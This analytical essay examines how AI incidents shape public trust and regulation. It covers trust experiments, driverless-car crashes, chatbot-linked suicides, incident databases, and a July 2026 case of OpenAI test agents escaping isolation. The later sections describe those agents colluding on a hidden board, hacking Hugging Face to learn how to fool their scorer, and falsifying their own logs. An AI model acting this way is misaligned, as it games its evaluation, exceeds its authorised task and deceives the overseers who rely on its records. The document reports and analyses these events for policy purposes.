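The warning-shot argument works only if people treat one AI system's failure as evidence about others. In experiments they readily do, and they usually generalise more from one AI's failure to other AIs than from one person's mistake to other people. Whether they are right to do so depends on what the systems have in common, which news reports rarely explain.

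### Experiments on trust in other AI systems

*Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) reports 13 experiments with 3,724 participants. In one, 205 people read a news article about a disabled woman in Arkansas whose home care allowance had dropped from 56 hours a week to 32. Some read that an algorithm had made the decision, which was true, and the rest read that a person had. They then rated how likely another algorithm, or another person, was to get the same calculations wrong in Kentucky, from 1 (unlikely) to 7 (likely). The average was 5.32 for the algorithm and 4.84 for the person. The gap was also about half a point in a nationally representative sample and among people with a background in computing.

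Longoni and colleagues think this happens because people see algorithms as similar to one another. In a further experiment, 502 participants rated algorithms doing this kind of work as more alike than people doing it (5.60 against 4.46 out of 7), and that difference statistically accounted for most of the gap. People who did well on a 16-question test about AI generalised just as much as those who did badly. But when participants read that states use different contractors, whose algorithms share very little, the gap shrank from 0.89 points to 0.19. It disappeared when the second algorithm only assisted a person who made the final decision.

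Every participant in the main experiments read about a failure, so there is no baseline for measuring how much the failure itself changed their opinions. Participants may have distrusted algorithms from the start, but if that fully explained the gap, telling them that the algorithms differed should not have closed it.

*The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2024) included a comparison without a failure. In its first experiment, 720 Americans read about an office assistant, either a chatbot or a human. In one version, the assistant deliberately installed malicious software that disrupted everyone's work, so that it would have an excuse for falling behind. In the other, it installed ordinary software and nothing went wrong. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how likely such assistants in general were to do various immoral things. The sabotage raised the rating of chatbot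 assistants from 2.74 to 3.93 and that of human assistants from 2.67 to 3.49, and the two increases did not differ significantly.

In the second experiment, with 684 people, the assistant had a name, Ezal, and participants rated how likely AIs in general and humans in general were to behave immorally. The rating of AIs rose from 2.51 to 3.61, while that of humans barely moved, from 4.05 to 4.15. Manoli and colleagues call this a double standard, but even after reading about the sabotage, participants thought AIs less likely than humans to behave immorally. They changed their minds more about AIs, as we would expect from Bayesian updating. Most adults have met thousands of people, so they learn little from one more bad one, but they have much less experience of AI and so learn more from a single failure.

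Participants in these experiments gave their ratings just after reading a short story about a single office, so nobody knows whether the effect would last a month. Manoli and colleagues also excluded about 18 per cent of the people they recruited, mainly because they misunderstood who or what the assistant was.

Newer work supports the basic finding. In *Once One Fails, All Are Suspect*, Dai, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments in different settings and again found that people generalised more from AI errors than from comparable human ones. They attribute this to a belief that AI is inflexible and cannot learn from its mistakes. If they are right, a company might regain trust by showing that it had corrected an error. On Longoni's account, its rivals would do better to show that their products are different. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*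 (2026), participants worked with several algorithms instead of reading about them. After one performed badly, they were less willing to use unrelated ones.

Generalising more from an algorithm's failure than from a clerk's can be sensible, because software can be copied. Suppose that a benefits program in Kentucky has a 10 per cent chance of being faulty, and that Arkansas's program then proves faulty. If there is a 30 per cent chance that both states run the same software, the chance of a fault in Kentucky rises to 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1, or 37 per cent. If the chance of shared software is only 2 per cent, it rises to about 12 per cent. The participants in Longoni's experiments did not know whether the software was likely to be shared, and they adjusted their judgments when the experimenters told them. Longoni and colleagues considered it unlikely that different agencies' systems were similar,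 but many chatbot products run on the same few underlying models and may share those models' faults.

### Driverless cars after Tempe and San Francisco

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver was not watching the road. Federal investigators found that the software had detected Herzberg more than five seconds before the impact but kept changing its classification of her. Uber's engineers had not designed it to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk, and they had set up the car's built-in emergency braking so that it was off whenever the software was driving.

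Arizona's governor suspended Uber's tests in the state. Uber also stopped testing in Pittsburgh, San Francisco and Toronto (Fortune, 2018), and sold its driverless-car division in 2020. Toyota and the chipmaker Nvidia paused their own tests on public roads, but Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, continued testing and opened a paid taxi service near Phoenix in December 2018.

After Uber's crash, the public became more afraid of driverless cars in general. AAA, the American motoring association, found that 73 per cent of drivers were too afraid to ride in one in April 2018, up from 63 per cent in late 2017, according to Automotive Fleet. Among millennials the share rose from 49 to 64 per cent, Fox Business reported. Another crash may also have contributed to the rise. Five days after Uber's, a Tesla using driver-assistance software crashed in California, killing its driver.

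An earlier death, in a Tesla in 2016, had much less effect. *Effect of Tesla Crash on Public Views of Driverless Cars* (Insurance Journal, 2016) describes a survey of more than 1,500 Americans, taken soon after they learned of the death, which found that interest in self-driving cars had fallen by only about three percentage points. The comparison is rough because the surveys asked different questions. The difference may partly reflect who was killed, since the man in the Tesla had chosen to use the software, while Herzberg was a bystander. Slovic's research suggests that people fear a hazard more when it seems unfair to those exposed to it. In AAA's 2018 survey, 63 per cent of adults said they would feel less safe walking or cycling near a self-driving car.

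The next famous accident began on 2 October 2023, when a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a General Motors company. The robotaxi braked but hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits and accused it of failing to disclose the dragging, which Cruise denied, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *A robotaxi, a collision, and the bumpy road to an AI future*. Cruise took all 950 of its driverless cars off American roads. In January 2024 an independent report blamed poor leadership and an "us vs. them" attitude to regulators, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). Cruise later admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false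 report, and General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024.

The accident gave regulators two reasons to worry, both mostly about Cruise. Its software had started driving again with a person under the car, and the company had not been open about it. Stanford CIS (2024), a law and technology centre, objected that "a driverless car dragged a pedestrian" had become shorthand for the whole incident, leaving out the human driver who hit her first and fled, and Cruise's attempted cover-up. Someone who remembers only the shorthand has no reason to treat Cruise differently from its rivals.

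California's regulators treated Waymo and Cruise differently. Waymo kept its permits, and in March 2024 the state allowed it to expand to Los Angeles. Axios (2024) reported that competitors' mistakes were making it harder for the remaining companies to win the public's trust. But according to Quartz, AAA's first survey after the Cruise accident found that about two-thirds of drivers were afraid of self-driving cars, little changed from the year before. In February 2026 Waymo said it was providing more than 400,000 rides a week in six US metropolitan areas. Tesla and Amazon's Zoox had by then started smaller services.

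A self-driving taxi company can grow quickly despite widespread fear because it needs only a minority of people to be willing to ride. In a Brookings survey after the deaths in 2018, 21 per cent of adult internet users said they were inclined to ride in a self-driving car, and a fifth of the people in a large city is plenty for a new taxi service. Growth depends more on permission to operate, which in California was up to officials who could examine each company separately.

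Those officials might still focus too much on the last accident. Cruise changed its software so that cars would stay put after a similar crash, which was worth doing. But the next prominent safety problem was unrelated. Waymo recalled its software in December 2025 because its cars had driven past stopped school buses.

### Tay, Sydney and deaths linked to chatbots

In March 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned from its conversations on Twitter. Within a day users had got it to post racist abuse and praise for Hitler, and Microsoft shut it down. In February 2023 Microsoft's new Bing chatbot, which sometimes called itself Sydney, told a *New York Times* reporter that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. It also threatened other users. Microsoft responded by limiting each conversation to five questions.

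Most people remember the chatbots Tay and Sydney as jokes at Microsoft's expense, although Tay's posts were vile and some AI researchers took Sydney's threats seriously. Developers learned from Tay to expect that users would try to corrupt a chatbot, and to filter what it posted. Sydney showed that a chatbot could become erratic in a long conversation and could profess love to a stranger, which seemed funny when the stranger was a journalist testing a new product. In hindsight, Sydney looks like a near miss that reassured people.

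In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, a company whose users talk to invented characters, after her 14-year-old son became attached to one of them and died by suicide. In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old who had confided in ChatGPT before his suicide sued OpenAI. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) notes that such lawsuits accuse the companies of inadequate safeguards. A suicide usually has several causes, and a conversation log cannot show what would have happened without the chatbot. Character.AI and Google agreed to settle several of the cases in January 2026.

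Legislators acted quickly. New York's law on companion chatbots took effect in November 2025 and California's in January 2026. Both require companies to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts and to tell users they are talking to a machine. California's law also requires companies to remind children to take breaks, and it lets people who were harmed sue the company.

The deaths had much of what lc thought a disaster needed to produce regulation. The product had a known seller, the families had records of the conversations, and the victims were children whose parents were willing to testify in public. De Freitas (2025), in *Don't Let an AI Failure Harm Your Brand*, adds that people judge AI more harshly when it seems human, as companion chatbots are designed to.

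People learned from these cases to look for a lonely or distressed user, often a teenager, who talks for months to a character designed to be agreeable. That threat model is much closer to a real danger than any lesson most people took from Tay. It may still be too narrow, because people also take personal problems to general-purpose chatbots. According to a survey cited by Mengesha and colleagues, 32 per cent of American adults had used a chatbot for health information by December 2025, and about 72 per cent of those had used ChatGPT.

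Some collections of AI failures still separate embarrassing mistakes from deaths. Indicator's *35 notable AI fails from 2025* (2025) leaves out self-harm because it is "less about accuracy and more about persuasion and safety". That is a reasonable way to organise an article, but it affects what readers learn. Those who know AI mainly from such lists will learn to check its facts, and those who know it from the lawsuits will learn to watch over vulnerable users, but neither group will have much reason to ask what an AI agent might do while nobody is talking to it.

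### What incident databases can show

The AI Incident Database, which accepts public reports and relies heavily on the news, held about 1,200 incidents in October 2025, and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a similar monitor. Both should be a better guide to what kinds of harm have happened, and how, than a few memorable incidents. They are much less useful for judging whether AI is becoming more dangerous, because neither records how much AI is used.

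The table gives invented figures for an AI assistant over two years.

| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Hours of use | 100 million | 400 million |
| Harmful incidents per million hours | 2 | 1 |
| Harmful incidents in total | 200 | 400 |
| Share of incidents that reach the database | 5% | 10% |
| Entries in the database | 10 | 40 |

The number of entries quadruples, while the risk per hour of use halves and the total risk doubles, so the number of entries is a poor guide to either risk. A person deciding whether to use the assistant should care about the risk per hour, while a health minister should care more about the total.

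Mengesha and colleagues tried to separate these quantities for conversations about suicide and self-harm. They found 8 matching entries in the OECD monitor for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After they removed duplicates and general articles, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025. Their software also estimated that the number of harms described in the AI Incident Database rose from 2 in 2024 to between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025. Almost all of that increase came from two entries, one about how many OpenAI users showed signs of suicidal thinking and the other about large numbers of harmful chatbot characters.

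They then used figures on chatbot use and OpenAI's published tests to estimate that Americans had about 4 million chatbot conversations in 2024 in which they sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and about 12 million in 2025. By their estimate, the number in which the chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it rose by about two-thirds, from about 2.4 million to 4 million, even though the share of such responses fell from 60 per cent to about 33 per cent.

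These totals could be far too high, because Mengesha and colleagues took results from OpenAI's tests, which used challenging conversations, and applied them to ordinary conversations and to other companies' chatbots. The direction of change is more believable, since the same error probably affects both years. Even so, their model gave only a 59 per cent probability that use had grown while the risk per conversation had fallen.

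Driverless cars allow a stricter test, because California requires companies that test them to report every collision within ten days and their mileage every year. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared those records with the AI Incident Database from 2019 to early 2025. The database never had more than four incidents in a month, while the state recorded as many as 22 collisions in a month. The two series were only weakly correlated (0.12). When Abraham and colleagues used each series to classify months by how serious the problem was, the classifications agreed 15 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent expected by chance. Some mismatch is to be expected, because the database also includes accidents outside California and accidents involving Teslas with a human driver in charge.

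Using mileage records from late 2020 to late 2024, they found that the number of incidents in the database stayed roughly flat while incidents per million miles seemed to fall, though the fall could have been chance. They warn that incident reports without a lot of context will probably make people think AI is becoming "more hazardous rather than more common".

Missing exposure data can also hide a danger. Abraham and colleagues found that recorded deepfake incidents (fake images, audio or video made with AI) surged in 2023, but after they adjusted for media attention and the availability of deepfake software, the risk seemed to have risen earlier, in March 2022. The result is tentative because they measured availability by how many people had bookmarked the software on GitHub, a code-sharing site. They also describe how easily claims about deepfake risk spread. A post on the AI Incident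 Database's blog called deepfake fraud a default business model, and four days later the *Guardian* reported in a headline that a "study" had found it happening on an industrial scale.

The databases also differ in what they count. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that the AI Incident Database includes events that nearly caused harm, whereas the OECD's definition requires actual harm. Nobody has settled whether a fault that recurs in a thousand copies of a model is one incident or a thousand. There is also no widely used system for reporting near misses with AI, although other high-risk industries collect them routinely.

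A larger gap is events that no outsider sees. Mengesha and colleagues note that news-based databases favour sudden, dramatic harms reported in English, and journalists mostly learn about products that people already use. Sidhu and colleagues likewise discuss monitoring only for released systems. If an AI model sabotaged a safety test inside a company, or someone stole an unreleased model, the event might never appear in the news. Two governments could also create a serious danger, without any single incident to record, by rushing unreliable AI into their weapons out of fear of each other. California now requires the largest AI developers to report certain critical incidents to the state, including some in which a model deceives its developer, but does not require the reports to be public.

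The lack of database entries about such dangers is therefore weak evidence that they are rare. Suppose each serious event inside an AI company has a 2 per cent chance of becoming public. After ten such events, there would still be about an 82 per cent chance (0.98¹⁰) that the database had no entry.

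## The OpenAI and Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 as a reference point

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion and announced it. If the agents had attacked only OpenAI's own computers, the public might never have heard about the attack, and incident databases would have had nothing to record. Members of Congress, state attorneys general and European officials have since responded, though several of their measures would not have stopped the break-in.

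### What the agents did

OpenAI was using a set of hacking exercises called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack software. OpenAI (2026) explained that it ran the test without some of the safeguards its public products have, to see the models' full ability, and in an environment it considered highly isolated. The agents escaped, and their attack on Hugging Face peaked between 11 and 13 July.

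Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) recounts that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer to ask whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July an alert from one of OpenAI's monitoring tools led the company to its own agents, and it publicly took responsibility on 21 July. According to *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, 'AI Kill Switch' Bill Was Introduced* (Virtualization & Cloud Review, 2026), the agents reached some internal datasets and several service credentials, but Hugging Face found no sign that they had altered its public models or datasets.

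OpenAI first said that the agents had wanted to steal the answers to the test. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) gave a different explanation in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, published on 26 August. Two of them work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and the third for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had sent more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. Within hours, the agents worked out how to produce the answer to any exercise. But they wrongly believed that the automated scorer would check how they had got their answers and fail them for cheating. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it.

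Many of the agents had exercises that were impossible to solve as intended. OpenAI found, in its own report, which Forlini describes, that 93 per cent of the exercises the agents discussed on the board were among the hardest 22 per cent. It also found that the agents behaved worst when they had a task that might be impossible and a lot of time to work on it.

OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents, so only a few per cent of them ever used the board. That may mostly reflect how many agents came across it. Of the 533 that were active on the board during the main attack, more than 90 per cent quickly joined in, even though they acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside their task. These agents were not independent tests, because many of them ran on the same model. In a summary of the investigation, Greenblatt (2026) attributes only about 5 per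 cent of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI has since released, and most of the rest came from a single internal prototype. The results are therefore strong evidence about that prototype and weaker evidence about other companies' models.

The agents also tried to falsify the records of their own actions. About 7 per cent of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined contained false entries, all of them small tests of how to falsify the records. The agents were trying to fool the automated scorer and only rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people.

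The investigation was narrow. The three researchers spent six days at OpenAI, looked mostly at the week of 7 to 13 July, and could not question the prototype, which OpenAI had deactivated. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. The agreed scope excluded OpenAI's safeguards, earlier incidents during training, and the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. In the comments on LessWrong's copy, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, one reader argued against calling such a report independent. The researchers disclosed these terms, and their account of what the agents did rests on more than a thousand transcripts. But they could not say how often similar incidents happen at OpenAI.

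### Why many people called it a warning shot

Many people called the break-in a warning shot because it did little damage but seemed to point to a much larger danger. In *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026), Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing company Apollo Research, asks what people should expect from much more powerful models if nobody could contain this one. Booth adds that similar behaviour inside a hospital or a power grid could have done far more harm. Dillon's research on near misses suggests that it is useful to describe the break-in as a disaster that almost happened.

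Heidy Khlaaf, who had earlier objected to comparisons based on human extinction, blamed weak engineering. She told Booth that such test environments are notoriously insecure, and that nuclear plant operators often disconnect their most important systems from the internet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a campaign group, agreed that companies need stronger containment but thought that even the best practices might eventually fail against more capable models. They disagree mainly about those future models. On either view, better isolation and closer monitoring would have helped with the models of July 2026.

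People inside the industry were less surprised. An OpenAI employee told Booth anonymously that to outsiders the break-in felt like a big warning shot, but that "related incidents have been happening for a while". The day before OpenAI took responsibility for the break-in, it revealed that it had shut down another internal system after a model got out of its test environment. In April, Anthropic had disclosed that one of its models had gained unauthorised access during internal use. The company found out when the model emailed a researcher who was having lunch in a park. METR had also documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

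The same event should therefore change an outsider's estimate more than an insider's. Suppose a loss-of-control catastrophe happens only if agents escape, their developer doesn't notice, and nobody then stops them.

| Invented estimates | Agents escape | Developer does not notice in time | Nobody can stop them | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider before July | 20% | 30% | 5% | 0.3% |
| Insider before July | 70% | 40% | 5% | 1.4% |
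| Both after July | 70% | 60% | 5% | 2.1% |

The outsider's estimate rises sevenfold and the insider's rises by half. Regulators of the new and old reactor designs similarly reacted differently to the same accident. The chance that nobody can stop the agents stays at 5 per cent because the break-in was poor evidence about it, since nobody had to shut down a system that was resisting shutdown. Many of the agents' runs, including those of the attack's main coordinators, had ended by the morning of 12 July, and Hugging Face contained the intrusion.

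Familiarity can also make people take a danger less seriously. The OpenAI employee said that the company always tries to patch an escape but can't patch everything a creative AI might do. NASA's engineers also dealt with damaged seals one at a time, and they came to regard the damage as normal.

### The bills in Congress

Most of the bills that politicians have promoted by citing the break-in were begun before it was known. Their sponsors already had proposals ready, as did the earthquake scientists in Birkland's study of focusing events.

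| Bill | Earliest known draft | Introduced | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI AGENT Act | 29 June | 21 July | Agents that shop and manage accounts for consumers |
| AI Kill Switch Act | 13 July | 23 July | Shutting down powerful commercial systems |
| FRONTIER Act | June, in a broader proposal | July | Safety plans, audits and incident reports from leading developers |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | September | 3 September | Security standards for organisations that use agents |

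Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the House two days after OpenAI's disclosure. The bill would require large AI companies to be able to stop their most powerful systems, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order them to do so. A company that defied an order could face penalties of up to $20 million a day.

The bill would probably not have applied in July. It covers only incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and as TechRepublic's *Congress Moves on AI Kill Switch After OpenAI Security Incident* pointed out, OpenAI's agents were taking a test. A lawyer could reply that the test ended once they attacked another company, but the bill also concerns systems that a company sells to others, and OpenAI never meant to release the prototype. Even a bill without these gaps could not have stopped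 the attack on Hugging Face, because a kill switch helps only if someone is watching, and the attack had largely died down a week before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible.

The bill covers some other dangers well, since a company would have to report a system that interfered with an order to shut down or hid its abilities or actions from a monitor, even if no harm followed. It is weaker on deliberate misuse. Companies would need to be able to suspend users who broke the law, but help with a biological weapon could become a reportable incident only after at least ten people had died or the damage had reached $100 million.

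In late November the bill was still in committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). House Democrats had just elected Lieu to lead their caucus, and he wanted Congress to pass the bill before the session ended.

Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, wrote the Stop Rogue AI Act, a House bill for organisations that use AI agents. Sabin (2026) reports in *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* that the bill would give NIST, the government's standards agency, a year to write guidance on keeping an inventory of agents, checking what they do and recording their actions in logs that nobody can alter. The standards would be voluntary for most organisations, but the bill would push companies bidding for federal contracts to meet them.

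Reliable logs would help against agents that try to falsify their records, and with better identification Hugging Face might have learned several days sooner who had attacked it. But a standard for organisations that deploy agents may not cover a developer's internal tests. The bill is better suited to a different accident, in which a bank or hospital buys an agent and loses track of what it is doing. It does little about people who use AI to make weapons. House leaders had planned no action on AI before a recess that lasted until after the November election, so the bill had little time to progress.

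Senator Mark Warner introduced the AI AGENT Act on the day OpenAI took responsibility for the break-in, which he cited when presenting the bill. The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), it would make large online platforms admit registered agents that act for consumers, and require those agents to protect users' data and keep auditable records. The bill mainly addresses competition and consumer protection, and would help most against an agent that spends someone's money badly or leaks their data. It would not have restrained agents in an internal hacking test, and the firm notes that forcing platforms to open their systems to agents could give attackers more ways in.

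Warner's less famous Secure AI Development Act is more relevant to the July break-in. The Office of Sen. Mark Warner's *Warner Rolls Out Comprehensive AI Legislative Agenda* (2026) says it would create a mandatory secure environment for testing the most advanced models before release, and a voluntary system for reporting incidents, modelled on aviation. The break-in happened during such a test. Officials could remove some of the danger by running the tests on well-isolated computers, but a company could still run its own tests elsewhere. The bill covers serious risks to public health as well as national security, so testers could check whether a model would help someone develop biological weapons. But King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* notes that the government could not block a release or make a company fix problems the tests found.

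The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a House bill sponsored by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, would have made the biggest difference to what the government knew. It would require developers to report any loss of control of an advanced model, whether or not it hurt anyone. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a LessWrong commentary, interprets this as requiring a report within 72 hours whenever a model breaks out of a test. A report could not have stopped the July escape, because OpenAI did not know about it in time, but reports of earlier escapes could have led officials to ask about the company's monitoring. The bill also covers biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber weapons, and would require large developers to pay for independent audits.

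As introduced, the bill would also stop states from adding certain obligations. In November Trahan outlined a version that would let states keep stricter rules, but nobody had published the revised text by late that month.

Congress did not appear close to acting. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor. House Speaker Mike Johnson warned against smothering innovation, and President Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world a hoax.

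The US government had acted much faster in June, over a different danger. The Commerce Department restricted foreigners' access to two new Anthropic models after Amazon researchers found a way around one model's safeguards that let users find and exploit software flaws. According to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026), Anthropic could not check its users' nationality and had to suspend the models for everyone until the department lifted the restrictions later that month. The government used an existing power to guard against possible misuse by foreigners, although no attack had taken place. This suggests that an available legal tool and a national-security argument can matter more than a dramatic incident.

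### What companies must report under state law

California and New York already have laws on incidents involving the most advanced AI models. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state, and its text, as summarised by the California Assembly and the law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), recognises four kinds:

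- someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), alters them or steals them, and death or injury results;
- a catastrophic risk comes true and does harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

*California SB 53* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. The break-in injured nobody and caused far less property damage than that, so only the law's clause on deception could apply.

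The law arguably required OpenAI to disclose the incident. The agents hid what they were doing, tried to falsify records and attacked another company, all of which might show that a later model could cause a catastrophe. But Wijk and colleagues found that the agents were mostly trying to fool a scorer, not their developer. The law also excludes deception in a test that the developer designed to produce it, although this exclusion may not apply to ExploitGym, which tests hacking. A court could reasonably decide either way, so OpenAI was not clearly free to stay silent, but it would have had a good argument for doing so.

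Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a think tank, told Booth that legislators had set the bar so high that companies would report only the most serious incidents. Booth describes both state laws as applying only to incidents that risk more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. SB 53 also covers a loss of control that injures one person, but Arnold's point still holds for a near miss that injures nobody. An earlier version of SB 53 was broader, but amendments limited some kinds of incident to those that result in harm, according to a California Legislature analysis.

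New York's RAISE Act has a similar history. Its sponsor, Alex Bores, said that the version the legislature passed would have required OpenAI to disclose the break-in, and that lobbying by OpenAI and others had weakened the version the governor signed. The legislature's version treated a model acting on its own, without a user's request, as a reportable incident if it was evidence of a greater risk of critical harm. It would have taken effect 90 days after becoming law, so it could have been in force by July 2026. The final version follows California's approach more closely and does not take effect until January 2027, so it could not have compelled a report in July 2026, whatever its threshold.

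Under these thresholds, companies don't have to report trivial faults, but regulators also don't learn about most near misses. A state that hears about escapes only when someone is hurt cannot tell how many came before the one in July.

### The lawsuit, the European Commission and OpenAI

State prosecutors could act whether or not the incident met a reporting threshold. A coalition of 15 states demanded answers from OpenAI, and on 16 November California sued the company, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, as the *Los Angeles Times* reported. In early December the case had only just begun. The prospect of a lawsuit might have persuaded OpenAI to spend more on monitoring beforehand. If California wins, companies will have a reason to guard against any harm that a court might find foreseeable, including misuse. They will have less reason to worry about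 gradual harms with many causes, which are hard to blame on one defendant.

The states' account of the break-in already differs from what happened. The prototype was only for internal use, but the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* says that OpenAI "released" an experimental model in July. Someone who believes OpenAI sold a dangerous product too early will want stricter checks before release, which would not have covered a model the company never planned to sell.

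The European Commission plans to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as December, Reuters reported on 4 December, citing Bloomberg. Both companies had disclosed that agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. The Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models only on 2 August, after the break-in. It can now evaluate these models, restrict their sale and fine companies up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act's code of practice addresses biological and other weapons, loss of control, hacking and harmful manipulation, so European rules cover more threat models than the American bills written for agents. But *The Next Web* reported that some lawyers think the rules' exemption for research covers internal tests, which would leave much the same gap as in the Kill Switch Act.

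OpenAI has called for national rules, which could be stricter or weaker than those of the states. Its position would be more convincing if it supported mandatory reports of events like this one. Bores says OpenAI lobbied against the version of New York's law that would have required them. Lieu has said he would reject a federal law that prevents states from going further.

The company also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, according to a September Reuters report. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks. A later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November. Shelving GPT-6.1 was costly, and it may have protected customers from an agent that exceeded its instructions. But withholding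 a release would not have prevented the July event, because a model can do harm during the tests a company uses to decide whether to release it.

Other changes at OpenAI address the event more directly. The company says it now watches its agents' reasoning, tools and actions more closely during tests and has isolated its research systems more strongly. According to the employee who spoke to Booth, OpenAI monitored agents on its internal coding platform carefully but did not by default monitor models under evaluation. Monitoring those models as well might have reduced the week's delay to a few hours. Outsiders have only OpenAI's statement that it now does so, because Wijk and colleagues had no mandate to check.

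### Public opinion and a resignation in September

The break-in seems to have changed what legislators talk about more than what the public believes. Quinnipiac University's poll of 30 September found that the share of Americans who expect AI to do more harm than good had changed little since March, and that more people were worried about humans misusing AI than about agents acting on their own. If the break-in had become the public's main image of AI risk, more people would probably have been worried about agents than about misuse.

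Polls can miss a small change, because with 1,000 people in each of two polls, a shift of less than about four percentage points could easily be chance. The question also gave people who already expected more harm than good no way to give a gloomier answer after the break-in. Even so, Quinnipiac found no change close to the ten-point rise in fear of driverless cars that AAA measured after Uber's fatal crash.

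The Pew Research Center has asked Americans for several years whether they feel more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI. The share who felt more concerned was 37 per cent in 2021 and 38 per cent in 2022, then rose to 52 per cent in 2023, and was 51 per cent in 2024 and 50 per cent in 2025. The jump in 2023 followed the release of ChatGPT, when millions of people first used a capable chatbot, rather than any single accident. These polls predate the break-in, so they cannot measure its effect, but they suggest that opinion can hold steady through several years of alarming news.

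It is not surprising that the break-in had less effect than a road death. It killed nobody, its victim was a company little known outside the industry, and explaining it requires several unfamiliar ideas. Slovic's work would predict that the break-in had high signal value for anyone who understood what happened, because it suggested that OpenAI did not know what its agents were doing. Most people probably did not follow it that closely. In this respect it resembles the Banqiao dam failure, which is a reference point for specialists but not for the public.

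Warnings from AI company employees in September are a competing explanation for the political interest. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and warned that AI could cause human extinction, and other current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI also spoke out. His resignation reportedly motivated one Senate bill. On 15 September, Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that several new bipartisan efforts had begun in the week since those warnings, and that the warnings had revived older bills.

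Coxon cannot have prompted the Kill Switch Act, which came in July, or the Stop Rogue AI Act, which came on 3 September, because both preceded the wave of warnings that Solender describes. The causes of later events are harder to separate. During the uproar over the resignations, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal asked for a vote on their bill for a federal programme to evaluate AI systems. They wrote that incidents of rogue agents had removed "lingering doubts" about the danger. The break-in gave them evidence, and Coxon may have influenced when they wrote, but they had introduced the bill in September 2025, so neither event gave them the idea.

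Quinnipiac's September poll, taken after both events, found little change in concern on the general question. Neither event therefore had much effect on the answers, unless the two pushed opinion in opposite directions, which is hard to imagine. If concern had risen sharply, nobody could have said which event was responsible.

### Which dangers the break-in makes easier or harder to see

The break-in deserves much of the attention it has received as evidence about loss of control. Hundreds of agents, most of them running one model, pursued a narrow goal by attacking an innocent company, and their developer did not find out for a week. This is a reason to be less confident that a company would notice such behaviour quickly. The break-in is weaker evidence that AI agents will seek power for its own sake, because these agents were trying to pass a test. But agents with an ordinary goal could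 do great harm if they attacked something more important than a repository of models.

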